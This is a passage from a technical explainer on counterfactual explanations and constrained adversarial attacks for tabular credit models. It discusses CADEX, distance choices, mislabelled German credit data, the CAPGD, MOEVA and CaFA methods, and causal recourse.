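d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD of income is the median distance between each customer's income and the median income of all the bank's customers. For incomes of £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £200,000, the median is £30,000 and the MAD is £10,000. The standard deviation, the more familiar measure of spread, is about £69,000, almost entirely because of the one rich customer.

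Suppose the MADs are 2 for savings and 1 for income, so that customers' savings vary twice as much as their incomes. To get the loan through income alone, she needs an increase of 0.75, which is a distance of 0.75/1 = 0.75. Through savings alone, she needs an increase of 1, which is a distance of 1/2 = 0.5. The savings change now has the smaller distance, so in its letter the bank tells her to save £10,000 and doesn't mention her income. Every row of the table is true of the same model, so what an applicant learns from a single row partly reflects the bank's choice of distance.

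The distance has to be corrected for scale, because otherwise the explanation depends on the units. If the bank recorded savings in thousands of pounds instead of tens of thousands, the weight on savings would be 0.3 and the model would make the same decisions, but the shortest straight-line change would become £56 in savings and £7,458 in income. Dividing by the MAD removes this dependence, since the MAD changes along with the units.

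Wachter and colleagues had another reason to measure distance by the sum of absolute changes. A person may use a counterfactual to look for mistakes in her file, and they thought it sensible to assume that such mistakes are independent of each other and occasionally large, which fits this measure. Minimizing the sum also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the explanation shorter. Moore and colleagues objected that it can't guarantee a limit on the number of changes.

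The MAD measures how much customers differ from each other, not how easily one customer can change. Ages vary a lot among a bank's customers, so dividing by the MAD makes a large change in age count as a small one.

### Grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6

Wachter and colleagues' experiment with law students shows the effect of the distance most clearly. Their network predicted first-year grades from a student's earlier grade average, law school entrance test (LSAT) score and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. A prediction of 0 meant an average student. For five students, they searched for the smallest changes to these inputs that would bring the prediction to 0.

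The results for three of the students appear below as grade average, test score and race. The network predicted 0.54 for student A, −0.57 for student B and −0.77 for student C.

| Distance | Race | Student A | Student B | Student C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (original data) | | 3.7, 48.0, 0 | 2.7, 18.3, 0 | 3.3, 28.0, 1 |
| Squared straight line | free | 3.5, 47.9, 0.9 | 2.9, 18.4, −1.0 | 3.5, 28.1, −0.3 |
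| Squared straight line | 0 or 1 | −1.6, 45.9, 0 | 8.4, 20.6, 0 | 5.3, 28.9, 0 |
| Rescaled by standard deviation | free | 3.5, 39.5, 0.4 | 2.8, 28.1, −0.4 | 3.5, 39.8, 0.4 |
| Rescaled by standard deviation | 0 or 1 | 3.5, 33.1, 0 | 2.9, 34.1, 0 | 3.4, 33.4, 0 |
| Absolute changes over MAD | 0 or 1 | 3.7, 32.4, 0 | 2.7, 34.9, 0 | 3.3, 33.5, 0 |

The first search barely changed the grades and test scores. It mostly changed race, to meaningless values like 0.9 and −1.0. To prevent this, Wachter and colleagues ran each search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the nearer result. Capping race between 0 and 1, as attacks usually do with pixels, would have removed the negative values but still allowed fractions.

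That fixed the problem with race but produced unrealistic grade averages. The search could no longer rely on race, and it changed the grade average instead because the distance counted one grade point as no bigger a change than one point on the test, even though grade averages cover a much narrower range than test scores. Student B would have needed an average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops around 4, and student A an average of −1.6.

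Rescaling the distance by each feature's standard deviation kept every grade average within the normal range, even when race was free to vary. But race still came out as 0.4 or −0.4, so the search needed a constraint on race as well. (The printed formula divides each squared difference by the standard deviation, but cancelling the units requires dividing by its square.) Switching to absolute changes over the MAD then left all five grade averages unchanged. Student A's explanation became a single statement that, with a test score of 32.4, the network would have predicted an average grade.

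For both black students among the five, including student C, every version of the search changed race as well as the test score, so the network's dependence on race appeared with every distance Wachter and colleagues used.

The recommended distance also fails for race and other features with only two values, unless exactly half of the customers have each value. Otherwise, more than half have the median value, so the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero. Anyone who uses the formula on real customer data has to choose a scale for such features by hand. Running a separate search for each combination of values doesn't scale well either, because ten yes-or-no features would take 1,024 searches.

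## Imposing rules on single features: the CADEX method

CADEX, the method of Moore and colleagues, handles yes-or-no features and features with more than two categories in a single search. These features can take fractional values during the search, but CADEX converts them to valid values each time it checks the network's decision. It also limits how many features change and lets an expert forbid a feature from changing in one direction.

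CADEX starts from the applicant's data, takes small steps that reduce the network's loss for the class "approve", and stops as soon as the decision changes. The result tends to be near the applicant's data because the search starts there and stops early. But unlike the formula that Wachter and colleagues proposed, CADEX has no term for distance, so it does not search for the nearest approval.

### Picking the features that may change

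Suppose the loss has these slopes at the applicant's data, with every feature in standard deviations. (Instalment here means the share of her income that would go on repayments.)

| Feature | Slope of the loss | Direction the search prefers | Rule | Slope after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of the loan | +0.50 | down | none | +0.50 |
| Age | +0.40 | down | may only rise | 0 |
| Savings | −0.30 | up | none | −0.30 |
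| Instalment | +0.10 | down | none | +0.10 |

If a feature's slope is positive, raising the feature raises the loss, so the search lowers the feature. Lowering the applicant's age would reduce the loss, but the expert has ruled that out, so CADEX sets the slope for age to zero.

CADEX then ranks the features by the absolute size of their slopes and keeps the top ones, up to the number the user allows to change. If two may change, it keeps duration and savings. It stores this choice as a mask of ones and zeros, here (1, 0, 1, 0), and multiplies the gradient by the mask at every later step, so instalment and age stay fixed throughout the search. The mask sets a hard limit on the number of changes, which Moore and colleagues found lacking in Wachter's method.

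To get a second explanation, CADEX skips the feature with the steepest slope and changes the next two, savings and instalment. The second explanation isn't necessarily worse than the first, because a steep slope at the start doesn't guarantee that a small change will lead to approval.

The slopes determine which features move but have little influence on how far. Moore and colleagues use an optimiser such as Adam, which divides each feature's gradient by that gradient's recent size. So in Adam's first step, duration and savings move equally far, although their slopes are 0.50 and 0.30.

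### Categories and whole numbers

A network usually receives a categorical feature as a set of columns, one for each option, with a 1 in the column for the applicant's option and a 0 in the others. This is called one-hot encoding. It turns the 20 features of the German credit data that Moore and colleagues used into 61 columns, because 13 of the features are categorical.

Following the gradient soon breaks the encoding. A category with three options might start at (1, 0, 0) and drift to (0.90, 0.25, −0.05), which describes no possible applicant. After each step, CADEX checks whether the second-highest value in the set is above a threshold. If it is, CADEX sets that option to 1 and the rest to 0. With a threshold of 0.2, the category in this example changes to (0, 1, 0). The original option started at 1 and is normally still the highest, so the second-highest is the one that the gradient has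 raised most.

Whole-number features need different treatment. If CADEX rounded the number of dependants after every step, a step of 0.01 would be rounded away each time and the number would never change. CADEX therefore keeps a working copy with fractions and, at each step, makes a second copy in which every category has exactly one option and the whole-number features are rounded. It runs the network on the second copy and returns that copy once the network's output for it is approval. CADEX rounds before this check because rounding a finished counterfactual could push it back across the decision boundary.

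The threshold also sets, in effect, how large a change in a number counts as equal to a change of category, even though CADEX does not minimise a distance. Adam moves all the selected columns at about the same speed, so with a threshold of 0.2 a category flips once the selected numbers have moved by roughly 0.2 standard deviations. With a higher threshold, the numbers would move further before any category flips, so their changes might be enough to alter the decision first.

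### Faults in the printed algorithm

Anyone who implements CADEX from the paper will run into trouble with the direction rule. The expert gives each feature a number Cᵢ, which is positive if the feature may only rise, negative if it may only fall, and zero if it may do either. Writing ∇ᵢ for the slope of the loss, the printed formula is

maskᵢ = 1 if (Cᵢ > 0 and ∇ᵢ < 0) or (Cᵢ < 0 and ∇ᵢ > 0), and 0 otherwise

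A feature with Cᵢ = 0 meets neither condition, so the formula blocks every feature that the text describes as free. In the example above, it would set the slopes for duration, savings and instalment to zero along with the slope for age. All four would then tie in the sorting, and the column order could decide which two CADEX selected. The formula would match the text if it kept the slope whenever Cᵢ∇ᵢ ≤ 0.

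The text and the printed algorithm also differ on sorting. Even with the direction rule corrected, the algorithm sorts the slopes by signed value, from highest to lowest, which gives duration (+0.50), instalment (+0.10), age (0) and savings (−0.30). With two changes allowed, it would pick duration and instalment, although savings is the second-steepest permitted feature.

A more serious problem is that CADEX applies the direction rule only once, before the first step. Suppose raising a 27-year-old's age would help at the start, so age gets into the mask. A few steps later, the other features have moved and the slope for age has changed sign. The search now lowers her age and may well take it below 27.

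A blocked feature can still enter the mask. If CADEX skips two features in the example, only instalment and age are left, and it selects both. The later steps don't apply the direction rule, so they use age's slope of +0.40 again and lower her age.

A simple remedy is to check the value after every step and reset any age below 27 to 27. This is better than blocking every downward step, because a search that overshoots to 31 can still return to 29. The same correction can keep a feature within a range, such as an income between zero and the highest the bank has recorded.

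Categories cause another difficulty, because the mask selects columns rather than whole features. It may select the column for the applicant's current option and none of the alternatives. That column can then fall from 1 to below 0 while the others stay at 0, which leaves all the alternatives tied for highest. Software normally breaks such a tie by taking the first in the list, so the recommendation could depend on the order of the options.

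CADEX also never changes a feature whose slope stays at zero, as happened with savings in the max(x₁, x₂) example. If CADEX finds nothing, some permitted change may still get her the loan.

### Three explanations for one applicant

Moore and colleagues trained their 15-unit network on 80% of the 1,000 German cases and kept the rest for validation. Age and number of dependants could only rise, and the category threshold was 0.2 throughout. For most applicants, at least three or four of the ten attempts succeeded.

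According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a bank in southern Germany granted all of the loans in these data between 1973 and 1975, and the label records whether the borrower paid every instalment on time. A "refusal" by the network is therefore a prediction that the borrower won't.

The paper gives three explanations for one such applicant, with these labels:

| Feature | Applicant | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 | Explanation 3 |
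|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration (months) | 24 | 21.74 | – | – |
| Amount (marks) | 3,123 | 2,563.85 | – | – |
| Instalment rate | 4 | 3.77 | 3.59 | – |
| Age | 27 | 29.31 | 31.09 | – |
| Checking account | overdrawn | no account | – | – |
| Sex and marital status | female | – | single male | – |
| Property | building society savings | – | real estate | – |
| Time in current job | under 1 year | – | 4 to 7 years | 4 to 7 years |
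| Purpose | new car | – | – | used car |

The third explanation is clear and concise, as Moore and colleagues say all of them are, but the first has an age of 29.31 and an instalment rate of 3.77. The team applied the rounding rule only to the number of existing loans and the number of dependants. An instalment rate of 3.77 isn't possible, because UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release of the same data, records the rate in ordered bands. Rounding would turn both 3.77 and 3.59 back into 4, the applicant's original value.

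In these data the standard deviations are about 12.1 months for duration, 2,823 marks for the amount, 1.12 for the instalment rate and 11.4 years for age. The four numbers in Explanation 1 therefore changed by 0.19, 0.20, 0.21 and 0.20 standard deviations, which is almost exactly the threshold at which a category flips.

Most likely, the selected columns changed together until the one for the checking account passed 0.2, which flipped the category and changed the decision. If so, the smaller loan, the shorter duration and the extra two years of age may have contributed very little. They would be in the explanation only because the search was also changing those columns until the category flipped.

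### Did the network favour men?

Explanation 2 changes "female" to "single male", which Moore and colleagues took as a sign that the network might favor men. They then found that they could produce a counterfactual changing sex to male for every woman the network refused, and concluded that the network was biased.

The first problem is that nobody can tell from these data who is a woman. Moore and colleagues took their labels from the code table in UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), and the table was wrong. Ulrike Grömping published corrections in 2019, and they change what the explanations mean:

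| Feature | Value | Old label | Corrected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | original | divorced, separated or married woman | woman who isn't single, or single man |
| Sex and marital status | changed | single man | married or widowed man |
| Checking account | original | overdrawn | no account |
| Checking account | changed | no account | at least 200 marks |

The applicant may have been a single man, in which case Explanation 2 changes his marital status from single to married. The code covers 31% of the borrowers, and nothing in the data separates the women among them from the men. The error has spread well beyond this paper. For example, *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) describes the data as loans to 310 women and 690 men. By the corrected table, the 310 include single men and the 690 include single women.

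The correction improves Explanation 1. Moore and colleagues read it as showing that this applicant would do better with no account than with an overdrawn one, which would be odd advice from a bank. With the correct labels, the applicant has no account and would do better with an account holding at least 200 marks.

The wrong labels don't affect the distances and success rates in the paper, because the network only receives columns of ones and zeros. But explanations consist of labels, so *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* advises against using the old version in research on explanations and recommends the corrected one.

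Even with perfect labels, the argument for bias would be incomplete. Explanation 2 changes the instalment rate, age, property and time in the job as well as sex, and those four other changes might have been enough to change the decision. The team also had up to thirty attempts per applicant, from ten skip settings and three limits on the number of changes. It reports no matching search for refused men whose counterfactuals change their sex to female.

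The result does show that the network responded at least slightly to this category, because CADEX can't move a column whose slope is always zero. To find out how much, one could change only this category for every borrower, rerun the network, and count the decisions that change in each direction.

### Undoing one change at a time

Freiesleben (2020) explains in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that a counterfactual that isn't the closest one possible still shows that a set of changes is sufficient for a different decision, but some of those changes may be unnecessary. In his example, two changed versions of a loan applicant both get the loan, and the only difference between them is that one also changes her from female to male. If the bank shows her that version, she will think her sex counted against her, when it made no difference.

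To find unnecessary changes in an explanation, one can return a single feature to its original value, keep the other changes, and run the model again. If the applicant still gets the loan, that change can be dropped. One then tests the remaining changes the same way, until undoing any one of them brings back the refusal. With five changes, this takes at most 15 runs. Moore and colleagues describe a procedure of this kind in earlier work by Thibault Laugel and colleagues, but CADEX doesn't include one.

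Suppose the applicant needs to gain 0.90 on the network's raw score, and the effects of her changes add up. The five changes in Explanation 2 might contribute 0.45 for time in the job, 0.25 for property, 0.16 for age, 0.10 for sex and 0.06 for the instalment rate, or 1.02 in total. These figures are invented, since the paper doesn't give the real ones.

| Change put back | Gain that remains | Decision |
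|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | approve |
| Sex | 0.92 | approve |
| Instalment rate | 0.96 | approve |
| Age | 0.86 | refuse |
| Sex and instalment rate | 0.86 | refuse |

The order of testing matters here. Someone who tests sex first will drop it from the explanation. Someone who starts with the instalment rate will drop that instead, and then find that putting sex back lowers the gain to 0.86, which makes sex look necessary. If the question is whether sex mattered, it should be the first feature put back.

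If changing only sex back to its original value brings back the refusal, that is evidence that the network's decision depends on sex. The network then approves one application and refuses another that differs only in that category.

Sex may still have been only a small factor. A search that stops as soon as it crosses the boundary often crosses it only barely, so undoing even a tiny contribution brings back the refusal. This probably happened in the real Explanation 2. Its two numbers moved by about 0.36 standard deviations, well past the point where categories start to flip, which suggests the last step was small. A slightly higher age might have made the change of sex unnecessary. The bank can check by freezing sex at its original value and rerunning the search, much as Wachter and colleagues did with race.

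This is also a reason to use different rules for different purposes. A bank writing to a customer will want to hold the sex feature fixed, since she can hardly act on it, but an auditor who uses the same rule will never see a counterfactual that changes it.

### Distance, transfer and later tests

Moore and colleagues also compared CADEX with looking up the nearest person in the training data who got the other decision. CADEX's counterfactuals were much closer than these people to the refused applicants in the validation set, measured by straight-line distance.

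It isn't surprising that the CADEX explanations are closer to the applicant than the nearest real borrower is. Changing one category moves two columns by 1 each, a distance of √2, or about 1.4. Two real borrowers who differ in eight of the 13 categories are therefore at least 4 apart, while Explanation 1 is only about 1.5 from the applicant. But the nearest real borrower certainly exists, and the comparison doesn't check whether anyone like the CADEX version does.

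In another experiment they trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, on the same data. For applicants on whom the forest and the network agreed, 86.1% of the CADEX explanations also changed the forest's decision, averaged over 100 repetitions. At least one explanation worked on the forest in 95.2% of cases, and at least two in 87.6%. So if the bank replaced its network with the forest, about one explanation in seven would stop being true. (Whether transfer of this kind proves that a change is meaningful is a harder question, especially for images.)

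The German data are one small dataset. Mazzine and Martens (2021), in *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data*, ran ten methods with default settings on 22 datasets, for a total of 3,925 cases. They recorded how often each method changed the decision, and how often it did so without breaking the rules of the data. Categories had to have exactly one option, numbers had to stay within the range that occurs in the data, and three datasets had extra rules linking features. These are the figures for CADEX:

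| Type of data | Decision changed | Decision changed and rules obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Categories only | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Numbers only | 90.3% | 42% |
| Both | 80% | 60% |
| All cases | 90% | 66% |

No other method succeeded in more than 33% of cases overall once results had to satisfy the rules. On data with both categories and numbers, the second-best method succeeded in 11%. CADEX lost no successes to the rules on purely categorical data, because it has a procedure for keeping categories valid, but it lost more than half on purely numerical data, where it had no procedure for keeping numbers in range. SEDC did best on purely numerical data, succeeding in 61% of cases. It replaces a feature with its average, so the new value is always in range.

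CADEX was reliable, but it made large changes to the original. Among counterfactuals that obeyed the rules, CADEX's were on average 4.54 from the original, against 1.5 for the runner-up, and they changed more than half of the features. By contrast, *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets and found that CADEX produced the closest counterfactuals of the methods that explain single decisions, though it often failed on mixed data and its results were only moderately realistic.

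The two studies scale the data differently and use different implementations, and each method's average covers only the cases it solved. CADEX solved many cases that the others didn't, and some of these may be harder and need larger changes. Because CADEX has no distance term, its distances also depend heavily on the step size and on how many features the user lets it change. A bank therefore has little reason to expect either result to hold for its own model.

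### Methods that handle these rules better

The smallest improvement is to keep CADEX and specify the rules properly. In CFEC, a *Python package for counterfactuals generation and presentation*, a user declares which columns belong to one category and which features may move in only one direction. DiCE, which returns several counterfactuals at once, also accepts a range for each feature and a weight that penalizes some changes more than others. Neither setting helps unless somebody fills in the values. In tests by Mazzine and Martens with default settings, DiCE changed the decision in almost 90% of the mixed cases, but it both changed the decision and obeyed every rule in at most 11% of all mixed cases.

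*NICE* (2021) avoids most of the problem by copying values from a real customer. It finds the nearest customer who got the other decision and replaces the applicant's values with that customer's, so it can't produce an instalment rate of 3.77 or a category halfway between two options. It also doesn't need gradients, so it can change a feature whose slope is zero. A bank would still have to check the direction of each change, because the nearest customer may be younger than the applicant.

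MACE translates the model and the rules into logical formulas and uses an exact solver to find an input that satisfies all of them, so any answer it returns obeys the rules. But it can only handle small models. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness setting* (2023) used counterfactuals to look for discrimination. Its experiments with MACE could only use neural networks with a single layer of ten units, fewer than the 15 in Moore and colleagues' small network, and some applicants got no counterfactual.

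The problem is easier for forests and other groups of decision trees, because a tree only compares features with fixed cut-off values. OCEAN (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) finds the nearest counterfactual by mixed-integer optimisation, a standard technique for problems that combine whole-number and continuous variables. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) introduces another exact method for such models and tests it on data with numerical, ordered, categorical and yes-or-no features.

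An exact answer also makes the undo check unnecessary, as long as the distance counts every change and restoring a feature's original value never breaks a rule. If the applicant could undo one change and still get the loan, the result would be a nearer counterfactual, and the solver would have returned it instead.

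## Imposing rules that link features, and changes a person can make

A loan application can obey every rule about single features and still be impossible. An interest-free loan of £3,000 over 24 months has a monthly instalment of £125. Suppose a search cuts the term to 20 months and leaves the instalment at £125. Each value is allowed by itself, but together they repay only £2,500, and repaying the full loan in 20 months would require instalments of £150.

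An explanation based on an impossible loan can point the applicant in the wrong direction. Suppose the bank's score falls by 0.01 for each extra month of the term and by 0.002 for each extra pound of the instalment, and the loan amount has no direct effect. The applicant scores 0.47 and needs 0.5.

| Amount | Term (months) | Instalment | Score | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £3,000 | 24 | £125 | 0.47 | yes, her application |
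| £3,000 | 20 | £125 | 0.51 | no |
| £3,000 | 20 | £150 | 0.46 | yes |
| £2,645 | 23 | £115 | 0.50 | yes |

A bank that used the second row would tell her to shorten the loan. If she did, her score would fall.

With so few features, one can find the right answer exactly. If L is the amount and T is the term in months, the instalment is L/T and the score is 0.96 − 0.01T − 0.002L/T. For £3,000, terms of 24 and 25 months both score 0.47 and every other whole number of months scores less, so changing the term alone won't get her this loan. The largest loan the bank would approve over T months is 230T − 5T², which peaks at £2,645 over 23 months, so she has to borrow at least £355 less.

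Exact solvers such as MACE do this for larger problems and, given enough time, can also prove that no permitted application gets the loan. For networks too large for such solvers, people use searches with weaker guarantees.

### Penalties for broken rules

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) defines the general problem as finding the smallest change, in straight-line distance, that flips the decision while satisfying every rule of the form g(x) ≤ b, where g can combine several features. An equation such as "instalment = amount / term" can be written as two such rules, one in each direction.

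Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, turned each rule into a penalty that is zero when the input obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a = b | the difference between a and b, ignoring its sign |
| rule 1 and rule 2 | the sum of their penalties |
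| rule 1 or rule 2 | the smaller of their penalties |

The impossible loan has a penalty of 25, the gap between £125 and £150. The search then climbs the gradient of

(loss for the current class) − (sum of the penalties)

so it tries to change the decision and repair the rules at the same time.

These aims can conflict. At the impossible loan, raising the instalment by £1 lowers the penalty by 1, but lengthening the term lowers it at a rate of 7.5 per month, so the search may undo its last change. Scaling the features changes these rates but doesn't solve the problem. Because the formula adds everything up, the search can also finish with a rule still broken.

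Simonetto and colleagues tested this on loans from Lending Club, an American lender, where the rule for the instalment includes interest:

I = L · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1)

At R = 1% a month, a £3,000 loan costs £141 a month over 24 months and £166 over 20. PGD (projected gradient descent), a standard attack that pulls the input back within a fixed distance of the original after each step, flipped the network's decision in 22% of cases, but its results never obeyed the rules. With penalties added, the results obeyed the rules and stayed within the distance limit in 62% of cases, but only 10% of cases met both conditions and flipped the decision. The team also ran plain PGD and then used a solver to move the result to the nearest point that obeyed the rules. This produced no valid flips, because the solver either found no solution within the distance limit or undid the flip.

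### Repairing after each step

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, improved the penalty method considerably. Their version, CAPGD, computes each new point from the last two:

z = P(xₖ + η∇L(xₖ))

xₖ₊₁ = R(P(xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)))

L is now the loss minus the penalties, and P pulls a point back within the distance limit. The term with 0.25 carries over part of the previous step, which steadies the search. R is the repair step. Where a rule defines a feature by an equation, R overwrites that feature with the value the others imply, so for a term of 20 months it would immediately set the instalment to £150. CAPGD also halves the step size η when progress stalls, and it runs twice, from the original input and from a random point nearby.

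The repair makes such equations hold, but it doesn't enforce inequalities, which still depend on the penalties. Because it comes last in each step, it can also push a point beyond the distance limit or back across the decision boundary, so the final result has to be checked for all three problems. On the Lending Club data, one network still classified 30% of the cases correctly after the attack without the repair, compared with 6% with it. On data about phishing websites and intensive-care patients, removing the repair made almost no difference.

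A repair can also keep the search from finding the best change. In the example above, the score's gradient with respect to the loan amount is zero, so a search that starts from the applicant's form never changes the amount. The search shortens the term, the repair raises the instalment, and her score falls. The random start may avoid this by beginning with a smaller loan. Substituting an equation into the model before computing the gradient works better. With L/T in place of the instalment, the score rises by about 0.00008 for each pound less she borrows, and a search that follows this gradient at a fixed term of 24 months ends at a loan of £2,640, very close to the exact answer.

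### Evolving a valid input

MOEVA, which Simonetto and colleagues introduced in 2021 alongside the penalty method, needs no gradients. It starts with many copies of the original input, which obeys the rules because it came from a real case. In each generation it mixes pairs of candidates, alters some values at random, and measures three things:

- the model's probability for the current class
- the distance from the original
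- the total penalty for broken rules

MOEVA gives priority to candidates that no other candidate matches or beats on all three counts. An answer is acceptable only if it changes the decision, stays within the distance limit and has a penalty of exactly zero. Because MOEVA needs only the model's scores, it also works with random forests and with rules that have no useful gradient. On the Lending Club data, it found acceptable answers for 97% of cases with a neural network and 42% with a random forest.

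MOEVA is slow because, with the settings from 2024, it tries 100 new candidates in each of 100 generations, which takes about 10,000 runs of the model for one input. Simonetto and colleagues therefore combined MOEVA and CAPGD in CAA, which runs CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only where CAPGD fails.

The table shows Simonetto and colleagues' results on Lending Club loans for five neural network designs. The flip rate is the share of correctly predicted defaults that the method turned into predictions of repayment while obeying all the rules and the distance limit. The rates are calculated from the accuracies they report.

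| Network | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | MOEVA time | CAA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 61% | 85% | 89% | 124 s | 83 s |
| RLN | 99.7% | 99% | 100% | 50 s | 10 s |
| VIME | 96% | 64% | 96% | 49 s | 13 s |
| STG | 16% | 17% | 19% | 60 s | 57 s |
| TabNet | 91% | 99% | 99% | 68 s | 23 s |

CAPGD alone took at most five seconds. It beat the much slower MOEVA by a wide margin on VIME but lost to it on TabTransformer, so it is worth running both.

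When CAA finds nothing, a bank can't conclude that the applicant has no route to a loan. On STG, an even slower search found slightly more valid flips than CAA, so CAA had missed some. A search can miss far more than that. On network traffic records with 360 rules, CAPGD failed on every neural network. One still had 94% accuracy after 100 generations of MOEVA, but zero after 1,000.

The combination also works on newer models that read a table of examples when they make a prediction instead of training on it. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues used CAA on two of these models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025). On the Lending Club data, accuracy on loans that ended in default fell to 8.5% for TabPFNv2 and 10.2% for TabICL.

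### Mining the rules from data

All of these methods need somebody to write the rules. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gets them from the data. It looks for combinations of comparisons that almost never hold between two rows of a table, and forbids them. For loans at the same interest rate, one such rule would be that, of two loans for the same amount, the one with the shorter term has the higher instalment. The applicant's own row, with 24 months at £125, is enough to rule out 20 months at £125. Ruling out 20 months at £130, which is also impossible, would take another row, such as one for another customer who borrowed £3,000 over 22 months at £136.

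CaFA first runs a gradient attack that respects the type and range of each feature and can limit how many features change. It then passes the result to Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, which changes as few features as it can to satisfy the mined rules. If Z3 succeeds, the result obeys all of those rules, but Z3 doesn't use the model, so its changes may undo the flip in the model's decision. CaFA works better than the earlier combination of PGD and a solver partly because its attack breaks fewer rules before the solver runs.

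A guarantee to obey mined rules is worth only as much as the rules. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured their quality on a bank's marketing data by checking how many real customers obeyed the rules, and how many deliberately corrupted customers the rules caught:

| Rules kept | Real customers who obey them all | Corrupted customers caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
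| 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

The 5,000 rules they used reject nearly 12% of real customers as impossible and accept a quarter of the corrupted ones. Even the hand-written rules that served as the standard for this test partly describe what is common in the data rather than what is possible. One requires every student to be single and no older than 35, which would stop a bank from giving a 40-year-old student an explanation that leaves their age and student status unchanged.

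The mined rules also didn't help in the most realistic test. The team took 11 real phishing pages and tried to rebuild each one by hand to match the attack's output. Up to about 55% of them fooled the detector, but adding the mined rules gave no improvement over changing as few features as possible. Eleven pages is a very small sample, but the result is plausible because the links between unchanged features stay intact. Mining also takes a lot of computation. Djilani and colleagues considered CaFA for their own datasets and found that it couldn't handle the number of rules involved.

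For now, a bank should write down the links between features that it already knows, such as the instalment formula, and use mined rules to find other possible links for an expert to check.

### How many attacks handle links

Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies that proposed attacks on models for tables. They sorted the rules into three kinds:

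| Kind of constraint | Example | Studies that handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutability | blood group can't change | 33 |
| Structural | age is a whole number from 0 to 120 | 38 |
| Links between features | total debt = mortgage debt + card debt | 28 |
| All three | | 13 |

Masks and rounding handle much of the first two kinds. Of the 28 studies that handle links between features, 19 enforce them explicitly, and 14 rely on handwritten rules. Thirteen rely at least partly on other means, mostly generators, which learn to produce realistic data and so may preserve the links without written rules.

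So even among the studies that focus on rules, only a quarter cover all three kinds. Since these studies are about attacks, "mutable" usually means that an attacker could alter the value, even if an honest person couldn't easily do the same. An honest loan applicant, for example, has to earn the higher income that a fraudster can type into a form.

### Valid inputs and possible changes

In the third explanation that Moore and colleagues gave for their German applicant, her time in her current job goes from under one year to between four and seven, while her age stays at 27. The changed application is valid, since many 27-year-olds have spent four years in a job. But she can't make this change herself, because she will be at least 30 by the time she has been in her job for four years.

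A rule about which changes a person can make has to compare the changed input with the original, whereas a validity rule needs only the changed input. For example, if the search adds a degree to someone's features, their age should rise too, because earning a degree takes time. The rule might be "no new degree, or an age at least three years above the original". Simonetto and colleagues' rule language can express this because a rule can refer to a feature's original value, and it handles "or" by taking the smaller of the two penalties.

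Rules of this kind only reject bad candidates. A causal model also predicts what else will change when a person acts. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, write this as Δx = Gᵀa, where a lists what the person does and G contains the direct and knock-on effects of each action. ("Recourse" is the usual name for advice on how to get a better decision.)

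For the applicant from the first example, who scored 0.41, each extra £1,000 of income added 0.006 to her score and each extra £1,000 of savings added 0.010. By income alone, she needed £15,000 more. But if she would save £400 of every extra £1,000 she earned, each £1,000 of income would raise her score by 0.006 + 0.004 = 0.010, and she would need only £9,000 more. A search that treats the features as independent therefore overstates the change she has to make, though in other cases, such as the shorter loan, it understates the change needed.

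This approach requires someone to know G, which can be difficult. The instalment formula is arithmetic, but we can only guess how much of a raise this applicant would save. A model that classifies applicants accurately may contain no information about that.

### Better scores and better outcomes

The same German explanation also changes the purpose of the loan from a new car to a used one. If the applicant only changes the word on the form, her score may rise, but she is no more likely to repay. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) object that advice like this amounts to telling people how to fool the model. Avasarala and colleagues add that it may not work for long. If many customers open dummy credit card accounts to raise their scores, the scores predict repayment less well, the bank retrains its model, and the old advice stops working.

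König and colleagues propose recommending only actions that improve the real outcome, here the chance of repayment, and designing the decision system to stay accurate after people have acted. Improvement then leads to acceptance. This guarantee assumes correct knowledge of what causes people to repay loans, which is a strong assumption.

Avasarala and colleagues choose the model and the advice together. In their setup, the model is a weighted sum with weights w, and the best action for a person is

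a = (κ/2) C⁻¹Gw

where C contains the costs of the actions and κ sets how strongly people respond. The bank works out how these actions would change both the features and the true outcomes, retrains on the result, and repeats until the model stops changing. In their experiments, the stronger the response, the more this improved on a model trained as if nobody would react. But on one of their two loan datasets, full retraining never settled down when the response was strong, although a more gradual version made steady progress. The method also requires a linear model and a known causal graph, so it is some way from helping a bank that uses a neural network.

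*A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) offers a simpler reply by separating advice from auditing. Advice should be limited to actions that improve both the prediction and the outcome. An auditor has no reason to accept that limit, because the bank ought to find out whether the word "used" is enough to get a loan. The objection is therefore strong against counterfactuals given as advice, but it has little force when they are only meant to describe what the model does.

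### What EU law asks for

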